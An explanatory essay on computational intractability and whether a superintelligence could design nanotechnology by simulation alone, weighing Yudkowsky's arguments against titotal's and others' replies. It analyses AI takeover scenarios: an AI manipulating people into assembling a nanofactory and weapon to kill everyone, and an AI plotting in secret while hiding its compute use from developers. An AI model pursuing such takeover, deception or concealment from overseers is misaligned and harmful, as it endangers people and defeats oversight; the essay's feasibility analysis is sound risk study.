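# Computational intractability and the limits of intelligence: can a superintelligence solve physical problems by simulation alone?

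## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A problem is computationally intractable if a computer could solve it in principle, but only with more time or memory than anyone could have. Intractability matters to a dispute about advanced AI. Some accounts of catastrophic risk assume that a superintelligence could design powerful new technology by thought and simulation (calculating what a physical system will do without building it), and that the technology would work almost at once. Critics, several of them computational scientists, reply that many physical problems take too long to calculate accurately, so the AI would still need experiments, which take time and can attract notice.

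Suppose an AI has read all published physics and chemistry and has to produce a molecular machine that nobody has built. The machine would consist of a few thousand atoms, grip one kind of molecule, and bond it to another at a chosen spot. The AI has to pick a structure and work out whether it holds together in water, how its parts move at room temperature, and whether the reaction happens only at the intended spot. It also needs a way to make the machine from chemicals that a laboratory can buy. At each step, the AI can calculate the answer or have someone test it by experiment. The two sides disagree about how many of these steps calculation could settle.

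The answer depends partly on how capable the AI is. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define superintelligence as a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. Such a collective would have at least tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and the system would have to do better in a tenth of the time or less. This is a very high bar, but it is relative to human performance, and the report calls such a system "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". It would still be limited by the speed of physical experiments, the finite precision of measurements and the resources that computation requires, among other things. The report adds that these limits do not easily yield predictions about any particular feat, so the definition leaves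 the case of the molecular machine open.

### No experiments, few experiments, or faster experiments

People who argue about such cases are often answering different questions. One is whether the AI could succeed at one-shot design, where it runs no new experiments and the first machine anyone builds works. Another is whether it could succeed with a few well-chosen experiments. A much weaker claim is that it would succeed sooner than human researchers, after a similar number of trials.

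Thinking faster, needing fewer experiments and designing in one shot would save very different amounts of time, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a human team needs 200 rounds of work, each with a week of thinking and a week in the laboratory, for a total of 400 weeks, or nearly eight years. An AI that thinks instantly but needs the same 200 rounds finishes in a little under four years. If it learns so much from each result that ten rounds are enough, it finishes in ten weeks. With one-shot design, it finishes in a single week with no failed prototypes.

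Evidence about one of these claims may not bear on the others. A robot laboratory that doubles the pace of research supports "faster" but has no bearing on one-shot design. Proof that some necessary calculation is infeasible would count against one-shot design, but an AI might still need only ten experiments where people need 200. The same is true of arguments from the nature of science. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that even a superintelligent system must wait for experiments on physical timescales, that most of its hypotheses will fail, and that running experiments in parallel helps only so far, because later experiments build on the results of earlier ones. If that is right, one-shot design is impossible for most new technology. But the argument leaves open how many experiments are required, and the difference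 between ten and 200 is most of what matters in practice.

### Four obstacles

If the AI's machine is made of ordinary atoms, not knowing the relevant laws of physics is the smallest obstacle to predicting its behaviour. Paul Dirac wrote in 1929 that physicists already had the laws behind all of chemistry, and *From digital hype to analogue reality* (Coveney and Highfield, 2020) quotes the passage. Experimenters have since tested those laws at all the energies that matter for chemistry, biology and everyday technology. Where a law is missing, as in parts of fundamental physics, a cleverer theorist may guess it from old data, but only new data can show that the guess is right. More computing power mainly helps in working out what each guess predicts.

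Dirac complained instead that the laws lead to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". Here the obstacle is the length of the calculation, and all three resources can help. Intelligence can find a better algorithm or approximation. More computing power makes the calculation faster, though sometimes only slightly, for reasons explained below. Data can replace part of the calculation when researchers fit a model to past measurements and use it to predict new cases.

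No amount of computing can supply missing facts about a particular system. Someone who knows every law of physics still does not know which metal ions contaminate the water in a certain beaker, or where the defects lie on a certain surface. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives this as a reason to doubt that a superintelligence could be all-powerful, since the supply of reliable information to infer things from is limited. For example, it argues that no system could predict who will commit which crime at which moment, because nobody has minute-by-minute data on people's feelings and circumstances. A chemist is in a better position because she can purify her samples and control the temperature. Intelligence helps indirectly here, by picking the most informative measurement or a design that works whatever the missing fact turns out to be.

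In a chaotic system, tiny differences in starting conditions grow so fast that long-range prediction fails. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) states that measurements of finite precision allow prediction of such a system only up to a finite horizon. If errors double every second, measuring ten times more precisely extends that horizon by about 3.3 seconds. Better data therefore help slowly, and extra computing power cannot supply digits that nobody measured. A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by predicting an average instead of an exact path, or by choosing a machine that works regardless of the path.

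### Fast, slow and impossible calculations

Whether a calculation is too long depends on how its cost grows with the size of the input. Call that size *n*: the number of cities on a delivery route, say, or of electrons in a molecule. The cost grows polynomially if the number of steps rises no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. It grows exponentially if *n* sits in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. A computer that does a billion steps per second would need these times:

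| *n* | *n*³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 1 second |
| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

Faster computers help the *n*³ method in the table far more than the 2ⁿ method. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power behind AI, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, or ten-billion-fold in a decade. If all of that growth applied to the problem in the table, the *n*³ method could handle inputs about 2,000 times larger in the same time, while the 2ⁿ method could handle only an increase of 33 in *n*. This assumption is generous, since part of the growth comes from better ways of training AI models.

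Still, knowing whether a method is polynomial or exponential is not enough to tell whether it is practical. A method that takes *n*¹⁰ steps is polynomial, but at *n* = 1,000 it needs 10³⁰ steps, about as many as a 2ⁿ method needs at *n* = 100. An exponential method that takes 1.1ⁿ steps needs only about 14,000 at *n* = 100, which is trivial for a computer. This is one reason a better algorithm can help more than adding any number of computers.

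Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation problems require, sorts problems into classes. P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time (*Transformation*, Quanta Magazine, December 3, 2026). NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "not polynomial", and includes every problem in P. In an example from Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026), solving a Sudoku puzzle can be painstaking, while checking a completed grid takes seconds. Strictly, the example concerns Sudoku grids of every size, since a computer can solve a newspaper puzzle immediately.

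A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for all of them. NP-hard problems that are also in NP are called NP-complete, and solving any one of them quickly would solve all of NP quickly (The News International, *AI and P vs NP problem*, 2026). A standard example of an NP-hard problem is finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 different round trips, and 20 cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that always finds the shortest one. However, NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often perform well with far less computation than the worst case requires.

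Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve. The question was still open in early December 2026. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-generated proof that VP and VNP, algebraic analogues of P and NP, are different classes. Two days later, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far" (Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*).

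The dispute about superintelligence should not depend on whether P = NP. A proof that P ≠ NP would show that some inputs are hard, but the molecular machine might not be one of them. A proof that P = NP need not come with a method fast enough to use, as Basu and Sabin point out. And according to *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, AI and other advances have already delivered most of the good consequences of P = NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken.

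An intractable problem has an algorithm that would eventually solve it but would take too long to be practical. It differs from an uncomputable problem, which no algorithm can solve in all cases, however large the computer or long the wait. The halting problem is uncomputable, since Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Most of what people call "incomputable" in arguments about AI and nanotechnology is actually intractable.

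### What it costs to write down a wavefunction

The Schrödinger equation, the central equation of quantum mechanics, governs the chemistry of the molecular machine. Its inputs are the charges and positions of the atomic nuclei and the number of electrons. Its solutions are the total energies the electrons can have and, for each energy, a wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the electrons. The square of that number gives the probability of finding the electrons in that arrangement. A chemist can use the energies to work out how strong a bond is or how easily a reaction happens.

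The difficulty is that the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Electrons repel one another, so the chance of finding one in a given place depends on where all the others are, and one cannot describe them separately. On a coarse grid with 10 points in each of the three dimensions, a single electron has 1,000 possible positions, and its wavefunction is a list of 1,000 numbers. Two electrons have a million joint arrangements. Three have a billion, and a laptop can store that many numbers at eight bytes each. The ten electrons of one water molecule need 10³⁰ numbers. One unit of sodium chloride, table salt, has 28 electrons (11 from the sodium and 17 from the chlorine), hence 84 coordinates and 10⁸⁴ numbers, which is more than the number of protons and neutrons in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰). The repeating cell of rutile, the common form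 of titanium dioxide, has 76 electrons and would need 10²²⁸ numbers.

The physicist Walter Kohn called this growth an "exponential wall". In his Nobel lecture, *Electronic structure of matter*, Kohn (1999) estimated that a molecule with *N* electrons needs *p*³ᴺ parameters, where *p*, the number of parameters per coordinate, is between 3 and 10. With *p* at 10 and *N* at 28, this gives the salt figure again. Kohn warned that only the logarithm of such estimates should be taken seriously. *Multiconfigurational Study on the Contribution of the Nondynamical and Dynamical Correlation Energies*, a paper on small molecules, describes solving the equation directly as still realistic only for the lightest atoms and a few two-atom molecules.

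But 10⁸⁴ is the size of the crudest exact representation, a full table with an entry for every arrangement, and is not a lower bound on every method. Some entries are redundant because swapping two electrons changes at most the sign of the wavefunction. Using this fact could cut the table by a factor of a few times 10²⁹. That would still leave more than 10⁵⁴ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth, so this saving alone would not make the table small enough to store.

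Giving up the table saves more. Kohn's example is the hydrogen molecule, which has two electrons. His rule of thumb suggests that a satisfactory wavefunction for it needs between a few hundred and 100,000 parameters. In 1933 the physicists Hubert James and Albert Coolidge used at most 13, because they chose the mathematical form of the wavefunction well. They calculated a bond length of 0.740 ångströms, which agrees with experiment, and a binding energy of 4.70 electronvolts, against a measured 4.75. But two electrons are the easy case, and Kohn did not expect similar improvements to take wavefunction methods much further.

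But he stressed that a chemist seldom wants the whole wavefunction. The total energy is a single number, and the electron density, the average number of electrons at each point, depends on three coordinates however many electrons there are. On the same coarse grid, describing the density of the salt unit takes 1,000 numbers. Kohn and Pierre Hohenberg proved in 1964 that this density alone is enough to characterise a system's lowest-energy state, as Physics Today's *A half century of density functional theory* recounts. Density functional theory, the standard approximate method for molecules and materials, rests on that proof. Its equations contain one term, the exchange-correlation energy, whose exact form nobody knew, so practical calculations have had to approximate it.

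## The view that thought and calculation could replace most experiments

The best-known defender of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has long argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. His short story *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern that carries a binary message. The first part ends after a month and a half and about four million bits, and scientists have ten years to study it before the next part arrives. Each part is one frame of a video from another universe, whose inhabitants seem to be running ours as a simulation. The scientists work out much of that universe's physics within a few frames. Much later for humans, but within three days of the first frame for the aliens, people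 read the aliens' physics papers, solve the aliens' version of protein folding, and trick one alien into mixing proteins that assemble into tiny machines.

The humans in the story represent a superintelligence, and the slow, rather dim aliens represent us. Yudkowsky's moral is that "even Einstein did not come within a million light-years" of using data efficiently. But new data matter more in the plot than this moral suggests. After ten years of study, the humans still have two rival theories of the first frame. The second frame refutes one of them, and the third forces a major revision of the other. The humans also benefit from experiments that the aliens have already done.

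Yudkowsky turned the story's ending into a forecast in his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). He describes a takeover in which an AI with internet access orders proteins from a commercial laboratory and persuades someone to mix them. The proteins form a crude first nanofactory, which builds the more advanced machines that kill everyone. He calls this his "lower-bound model" because a superintelligence might find something better. The outline includes no failed prototypes, so at least the first nanofactory works on the first try. He adds that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that he hears this less since AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

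He has since stated the view more cautiously. The takeover scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, does not depend on nanotechnology. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), part of the book's online supplement, they guess that a superintelligence could develop advanced nanotechnology because the task seems "mostly like a cognitive challenge", and they do not expect testing to take long.

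Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) concede in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* that even very fast thinkers sometimes have to wait for results. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, not 18, because picking out the groceries still takes an hour. But they argue that better thinking can shorten that hour too, and list six ways to do it.

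Only two of the six methods avoid the experiment altogether. The AI may realise that old observations already contain the answer, or it may build a device that works whichever of its best guesses is right. In the other four, it still experiments, but it finds a quicker test, runs many unreliable tests in parallel, combines several tests and untangles the results, or builds equipment that runs the tests faster. The Human Genome Project is also an example of faster experiments. Better methods and equipment helped it finish two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, but researchers still had to read the genome. Most of the list therefore supports the claim that an AI would need fewer or faster experiments, and much less of it supports one-shot design.

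### How much the data could reveal

Yudkowsky accepts that data limit what anyone can infer. On average, one bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Twenty ideal bits can therefore single out one possibility in a million, and an ordinary webcam image contains millions of bits. He concludes that the limit is far above anything people achieve.

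He describes the limit using Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. The method treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from and gives a program that is *L* bits long a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ. It discards every program whose output contradicts the data, then predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. If one remaining program is ten bits shorter than another, its prediction counts 1,024 times as much.

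No computer can carry out this method. It considers programs of every length, and there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits, which is about two lines of typed text. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and Turing's result on the halting problem means no algorithm can identify all of them.

The method also ignores computing time. Two programs of the same length count equally, even if one needs a second to make its prediction and the other needs a trillion years. For the molecular machine, this leaves out the main difficulty. A program that solves the Schrödinger equation on a grid can be very short, so Solomonoff induction would give it a large weight and use its answers, however much computation they required. A real computer running that program would have to store more numbers than there are atoms in the Earth. So Solomonoff induction shows how much one could learn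 from data with unlimited computing, but not how close a physical machine could get to that limit. Yudkowsky himself would bet that no superintelligence will come close, though not "at very extreme odds".

### The falling apple

Yudkowsky's most disputed claim in the story is that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal replied in 2023 that this is wrong, or at least misleading.

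titotal grants that the first few frames would reveal a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the AI could infer that it is a solid object in three-dimensional space. A third frame could show that it is speeding up. But further frames soon add little, and many different laws fit all of them. The apple might accelerate because masses attract each other, because the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation is not even the obvious choice. It requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture.

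A second apple in the picture would not help. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that each would move about a nanometre in ten seconds, if nothing else disturbed them. (titotal gives a tenth of that, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. The AI would see two objects with mass fall side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against Newton.

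General relativity is even harder to detect, because its predictions for an apple near the Earth differ from Newton's by only about one part in a billion. Suppose that a program containing general relativity is 100 bits longer (an invented number) than one in which things simply accelerate downwards. Solomonoff induction then gives the longer program about 10³⁰ times less weight at the start, and if both programs predict the same pixels, no number of frames will change that ratio. titotal also illustrates the article with pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics, made with code that contains neither theory of gravity.

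Part of this disagreement is about wording. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would think general relativity fairly likely, but Yudkowsky wrote only that the AI would be considering it. Solomonoff induction considers every computable theory before the first frame arrives, so the weaker claim is true of this ideal reasoner but gives it nothing to act on. A better defence is that real photographs contain more than the positions of objects. For instance, their colours depend on the physics of light, and the existence of apples depends on chemistry. Someone who thinks easily in curved geometry might also find general relativity simpler than we do. These points may be right, but a webcam records only three broad bands of colour, and it is hard to see how those could reveal a difference of one part in a billion.

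I think titotal's reply defeats the idea that enough intelligence can make up for any lack of data.

The data have to bear on the question, and often someone has to build an instrument to get them. To measure the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. But this reply doesn't refute Yudkowsky's comparison with humans. titotal agrees that an AI could derive the laws of physics far faster than people did, if it had the same experimental results. The AI also wouldn't have to start from three frames of video. If it could read the internet, it could look up the laws that govern chemistry, and would then have to work out what they imply for a particular machine.

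### Einstein and his imitators

Yudkowsky and Soares give a better example of how much can be learned from old data. General relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. In their view, this was enough for careful thinkers to tell that the theory was correct, even before astronomers photographed a solar eclipse in 1919 and confirmed that the sun bends starlight. They argue that scientists insist on new observations because people are prone to hindsight bias and sometimes cheat, and that a better reasoner would not need to.

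This is a fair point about how much confirmation a good theory needs. But Einstein could check his theory against Mercury only because astronomers had long been measuring its orbit precisely. If nobody has ever made a certain molecule, there may be no existing measurement that shows how it behaves.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, draws a different lesson from Einstein. He agrees that Einstein had little data, too little to find the theory by generalising from it. Einstein had to leap to new axioms, and Zahavy argues that large language models cannot make such a leap, although they could plausibly deduce the consequences of axioms supplied to them.

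Some researchers have tested this view by training models only on old texts. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes one such model, trained on material written before 1900. The model mostly failed, but when its maker described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Another team gave a model the orbits of planets in several simulated solar systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law, and the model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each one.

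The second result is a small-scale example of titotal's point, since a model can fit the orbits without finding the law behind them. Neither result is strong evidence about a superintelligence, which would by definition be far better at this than the systems tested. Successes can be equally weak evidence. In *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, an online discussion of a program that had rediscovered physical laws, a commenter who is evidently Yudkowsky called the result "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". The program's makers had told it what kind of law to look for.

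### Old experiments and living cells

An AI designing a molecular machine would have far more data than a webcam provides. It could read the published results of chemistry and biology, and it could study living cells, whose parts evolved through billions of years of trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cells as proof that remarkable molecular machines are possible. Kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo along fibres inside cells, takes up to 200 steps a second. Algae are microscopic solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day. Ribosomes, found in every cell, can assemble a huge variety of proteins from genetic instructions. The AI could adapt these parts instead of starting from nothing.

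But a designer can't tell from the existence of kinesin which new machine will work. Evolution needed an enormous number of trials to find kinesin, and most of the failures left no record. The surviving proteins are also a biased sample because, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves stress, evolution can reach only designs that are useful at every step along the way. Cells therefore contain little information about other designs. This makes the argument from kinesin strongest for machines that closely resemble natural proteins. It is much weaker for the stiff, diamond-like machinery that the engineer Eric Drexler proposed, which Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to be able to develop.

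### Choosing a design that is easy to predict

A designer can choose a design whose behaviour she can calculate and reject the rest, so she does not have to predict how arbitrary matter behaves. Drexler gives the example of a water pipe, which delivers water to the tap even though nobody can predict the turbulent flow inside it in detail. He based his proposed computers on sliding diamond rods because they were easier to analyse than electronics at the same scale.

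Safety margins can also reduce the need for experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a 1998 design by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas for an artificial red blood cell, essentially a pressure tank a thousandth of a millimetre across. Freitas calculated that a tank made of diamond or corundum would withstand 100,000 atmospheres, and proposed filling it to only 1,000. Even if he had overestimated its strength tenfold, the tank would still hold ten times the planned pressure.

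The same approach can work for chemical reactions, but small errors matter more there. A reaction must cross an energy barrier, and at room temperature an error of 0.06 electronvolts in the calculated barrier changes the predicted speed about tenfold. Even James and Coolidge's excellent calculation for the hydrogen molecule was off by a few hundredths of an electronvolt. A careful designer would therefore choose a reaction whose barrier is, say, 0.5 electronvolts lower than that of any competing reaction. If the calculated difference were wrong by 0.1 electronvolts, the intended reaction would still be millions of times faster, other things being equal.

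This is probably the best argument for the view, because even if exact simulation is impossible, a design with wide margins doesn't need it. However, the designer still has to find a useful design with such margins, and nobody knows how common those are among molecular machines. Margins also protect only against problems the designer has thought of. A pressure tank with a hundredfold margin may still have a valve that sticks, or be impossible to manufacture. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that Freitas's exact design would work, and write that a first idea for something so new and complex is "almost guaranteed to run into issues somewhere".

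### Trying several designs at once

They answer that an engineer needs only one success, even if a thousand other attempts fail. If each of 100 designs independently has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is more than 99%. Redundancy inside a single machine also helps. A machine with ten essential parts, each 90% likely to work, has a 35% chance of working. With three independent versions of every part, any one of which is enough, the chance rises to 99%.

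These figures depend heavily on the designs failing independently of one another. If the AI used the same flawed approximation for all 100, they could all fail together. It could reduce this risk by basing the designs on different methods and different chemistry, but it cannot guard against a mistake it doesn't know it is making. The figures also depend on each design's chance of working. If that chance is one in a million, the chance that at least one of 100 designs works is still only about one in 10,000.

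Making 100 designs also takes more material and more laboratory work than making one, and is easier to notice. Unless it is obvious which design works, someone has to test them all to find out. The AI would then still be relying on experiments, though it might need only one round.

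## The view that some physical problems are out of reach of calculation

After an essay about a falling apple, titotal wrote a second one about an AI that can look up the laws of physics. In it, titotal argues that using those laws takes computing time, which is finite.

When an exact answer would take too much computation, people have to settle for an approximate one. For example, a fast method is guaranteed to find a round trip through a set of cities that is at most 50% longer than the shortest one, provided that a detour is never shorter than the direct road. Physicists approximate the Schrödinger equation for the same reason. titotal does this for materials and gives the example of the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. According to the essay, no practical method is guaranteed to calculate the band gap of an arbitrary material to within 1%. In a later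 conference report, *AI is not taking over material science (for now)*, titotal writes that even the best methods can be off by 10% or more, and that nobody knows how to prevent this.

titotal argues that mathematics limits the accuracy anyone can reach with a given amount of computing, so a superintelligence might find better approximations but could not exceed that limit. Problems also differ in difficulty by many orders of magnitude, so an AI that could accurately predict a material's band gap might still fail to predict how easily electrons move through it. And calculation can't supply missing facts, such as a password that someone has chosen. These points are true, but titotal acknowledges that nobody knows where the mathematical limits lie. The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that calculation would be enough, but a much weaker reason to conclude that it would not be.

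If AI made every simulation a hundred times faster, titotal thinks researchers would soon use up the gain and move on to harder problems. With a method whose computing time grows as the cube of the number of electrons, a hundredfold speed-up allows systems only about 4.6 times larger. An AI plotting in secret would also have to divide its computing power between the plot and its official work. If it used half for protein models, it would look slow beside a rival system, and its developers might replace or investigate it.

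### Five steps to a nanofactory

titotal applies this reasoning to Yudkowsky's nanofactory scenario. The essay splits the plan into five tasks. For each, it asks whether the AI could succeed within the first few tries, with almost no experiments, which is what titotal means by "computable". titotal stresses that the answers are guesses.

| What the AI has to get right | titotal's guess | Main reason |
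|---|---|---|
| Dealing with the people involved | Easily computable | AI can already pass for human in brief exchanges, though it can't rule out bad luck |
| Designing proteins that form a working nanofactory | Unlikely to be computable | The AI must predict how the proteins interact with their surroundings, as well as their shape |
| Getting the first factory to build a better one | Not computable without mistakes | Mistakes here cost little, so the AI can afford them |
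| Making a weapon that works on everyone | Probably not computable | Human bodies and their environments vary too much |
| Coordinating an attack across the planet | Probably not computable | Conditions vary too much, and a partial attack would alert the survivors |

Errors can build up from one calculation to the next. If the nanofactory takes instructions from electrical signals, the AI has to predict the electrical behaviour of proteins using shapes that are also predictions. titotal estimates a chance above 99% that at least one of the five tasks is out of reach, and argues that one such task is enough to make the plan fail.

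titotal gives no figures for the separate tasks, but it is easy to see what figures would produce this result. Suppose the AI can manage the two tasks where titotal sees little difficulty: dealing with people and improving the first factory. Give each of the other three a 20% chance of being computable, an invented number that roughly fits "unlikely" and "probably not". If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are computable is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The chance that at least one is not computable is then 99.2%.

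Now suppose the three tasks have something in common. There is a 20% chance that the AI finds a generally accurate way to simulate molecules and living things. If it does, each task is 90% likely to be computable, and if it doesn't, each is only 2.5% likely to be. Each task still has a 20% chance overall. But the chance that all three are computable is now about 14.6%, or 18 times higher than before, and the chance that at least one is not has dropped to about 85%.

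The truth is probably somewhere in between. Designing a nanofactory and a weapon would both require predicting how molecules behave, so success at one makes success at the other more likely. But the AI could not learn what conditions are like all over the planet from better chemistry. The plan probably fails in both examples, but a 15% chance that someone could calculate a way to kill everyone is much more alarming than a 0.8% chance.

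The estimate also covers only one plan, carried out with hardly any experiments, and titotal doubts that a real AI would choose that plan. *Where do you lie on two axes of world manipulability?* separates how far anyone could rearrange matter in principle from how easily a superintelligence could do it. titotal's calculations concern the second question. titotal notes that nobody knows whether nanofactories like those in the scenario are possible at all. The argument would apply even if they were.

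### How long new technology has taken

*Contra EY*, a 2022 blog post, reaches a similar conclusion from history. It points out that Yudkowsky's scenario tacitly assumes the AI can do without trial and error. Human engineers have sometimes worked very fast when they could build on decades of earlier work. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna made the first batch of its COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. The post finds much longer gaps where there was little to build on, such as 36 years between the first synthetic mRNA vaccines and the first mass-produced one, and 40 years between Einstein's work on relativity and the atomic bomb. It puts nanofactories in this second group and predicts that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could manage without human workers.

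The history doesn't support such a precise figure. A reply to the post points out that the gaps include years when few people were working on the problem or when the right materials didn't exist. The gaps also depend on when one starts counting. For example, the first atomic bomb exploded less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission at the end of 1938. The post also claims that the first mass-produced aeroplane came 23 years after the Wright brothers' first successful one, but factories built thousands of aircraft during the First World War.

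*Contra EY* also cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping the density of computer chips growing at a constant rate took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. The post infers that even an AI would need more and more resources to make progress. However, an AI might be able to supply 18 times as much thinking fairly easily, so the finding suggests a limit on AI mainly to the extent that the extra work has to be done in laboratories and factories.

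The post is more convincing about what the AI would depend on in the meantime. Even a pencil requires wood, graphite, metal and rubber from several countries, and a supply chain that employs millions of people. Highly automated factories still need people to bring in materials, change the tooling and do the final assembly and testing. The post quotes another writer as saying that it takes 14 to 24 weeks to turn raw materials into finished computer chips in an existing plant. A superintelligence might find a faster process, but someone would first have to build the machines for it.

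### Machines made of untested parts

*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* bases its argument on what the AI would need to know, not on how long past inventions took. The AI might need far less data than people do, but it would still need some, and nobody has measured how the parts of a new kind of nanomachine behave. The post compares this to particle physics, where researchers need accelerators because they can't learn what happens at very high energies from the noise in other measurements.

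People sometimes build complicated machines that work the first time. For example, an experienced engineer can design a new circuit board, have a factory make it, and reasonably expect it to work. The post argues that this is possible because the engineer uses well-understood chips that were designed to behave predictably. No comparable set of parts exists for nanomachinery. Living cells come closest, but the AI would have to turn them into a network that can run software and communicate with it, which would be a large research project.

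According to the post, the AI could not simulate everything instead, because the calculation would be far too large. Even when physicists say they have derived a result from first principles, they have often ignored many details, and only experiments can show whether those details mattered.

A commenter on the nanobots post answers that engineers don't simulate every electron in a circuit. They study the transistor in detail once, then use a simple model of it in every design. The AI might likewise need heavy computation only for a few basic parts, and it could check its methods against published measurements of other substances. This would make the problem much smaller. But engineers built and tested many transistors before they had reliable ones, and if the AI gets a basic part wrong, every design that uses it may fail. Another commenter argues that an AI that has just reached the internet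 would have limited computing, and might need nanotechnology to build the computers with which to design nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky replied to the post that the same style of argument would have led people in 2008 to rule out predicting the structures of natural proteins, which AlphaFold 2, a program nowhere near superintelligent, later did. He had claimed only that a superintelligence could predict the folding of proteins it had chosen because they fold predictably.

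This is evidence against inferring that a problem is out of reach only because its equations are complicated. But AlphaFold 2 learned from a large database of structures that experimenters had already measured, and no such database exists for a new kind of machine. *A Critique of Yudkowsky’s Protein Folding Heuristic* adds that the successful folding of the proteins evolution happened to keep does not show that folding is easy in general.

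### What "incomputable" means

titotal's use of the word "incomputable" has drawn criticism too. *10 quick takes about AGI* calls it misleading to say that one incomputable step makes the whole plan incomputable. Even if a problem is hard in general, an AI only has to solve the instance in front of it, and it might find a regularity there or avoid the problem altogether. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, argues more broadly that complexity gives little reason to expect AI to be weak, partly because small advantages in intelligence can bring disproportionately large rewards.

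The critics are right about the word, and nobody has stated titotal's five tasks precisely enough to say how hard they are. But titotal's evidence does not depend on complexity classes. The methods that get band gaps wrong all run in polynomial time, and they fail on particular materials, some as simple as diamond. A method designed for diamond might do better, but its inventor would still need a way to check that it was right.

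The objection is stronger when the AI can choose which problem to solve. The investment firm Pebblebed has argued that hard problems will probably limit AI systems just as they limit people, and that developers could use such problems to confine AI, much as cryptographers use them to protect messages. But cryptographers choose problems that seem hard for everyone, while an AI designing a machine could choose parts that are easy to predict.

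### Plans that nobody has thought of

titotal chose the nanofactory plan because Yudkowsky had called it a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. If that plan fails, after its author has spent two decades on the subject, perhaps the others would fail too. Critics reply that an AI smarter than people would not have to choose from plans that people can list. They draw a comparison with computer security, where attackers have broken mathematically sound codes by timing the devices that run them. The proofs of security were correct, but they assumed that an attacker had no access to such clues.

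titotal answers that one could defend any claim in this way, however absurd. Suppose someone says that a newly started AI could kill everyone on Earth within a minute by means of a gamma-ray burst, and a physicist shows that it couldn't. To reply that the AI would think of something else is no evidence for the original claim. titotal believes that no practical plan could guarantee human extinction, although one with something like a 0.01% chance of success might exist.

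The scope of titotal's argument depends on why the nanofactory plan fails. If the plan fails because new machinery rarely works without testing, the same weakness affects every plan that relies on untested machinery, including plans nobody has written down, but not plans that rely on existing technology.

An AI also doesn't need to be perfect to win against people. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, can win without always finding the best move because his opponents make worse ones. Imperfect predictions therefore don't make an AI harmless. But this argument doesn't apply to the behaviour of molecules, because a protein that doesn't do its job is no use to the AI, even if human designers would have produced something worse.

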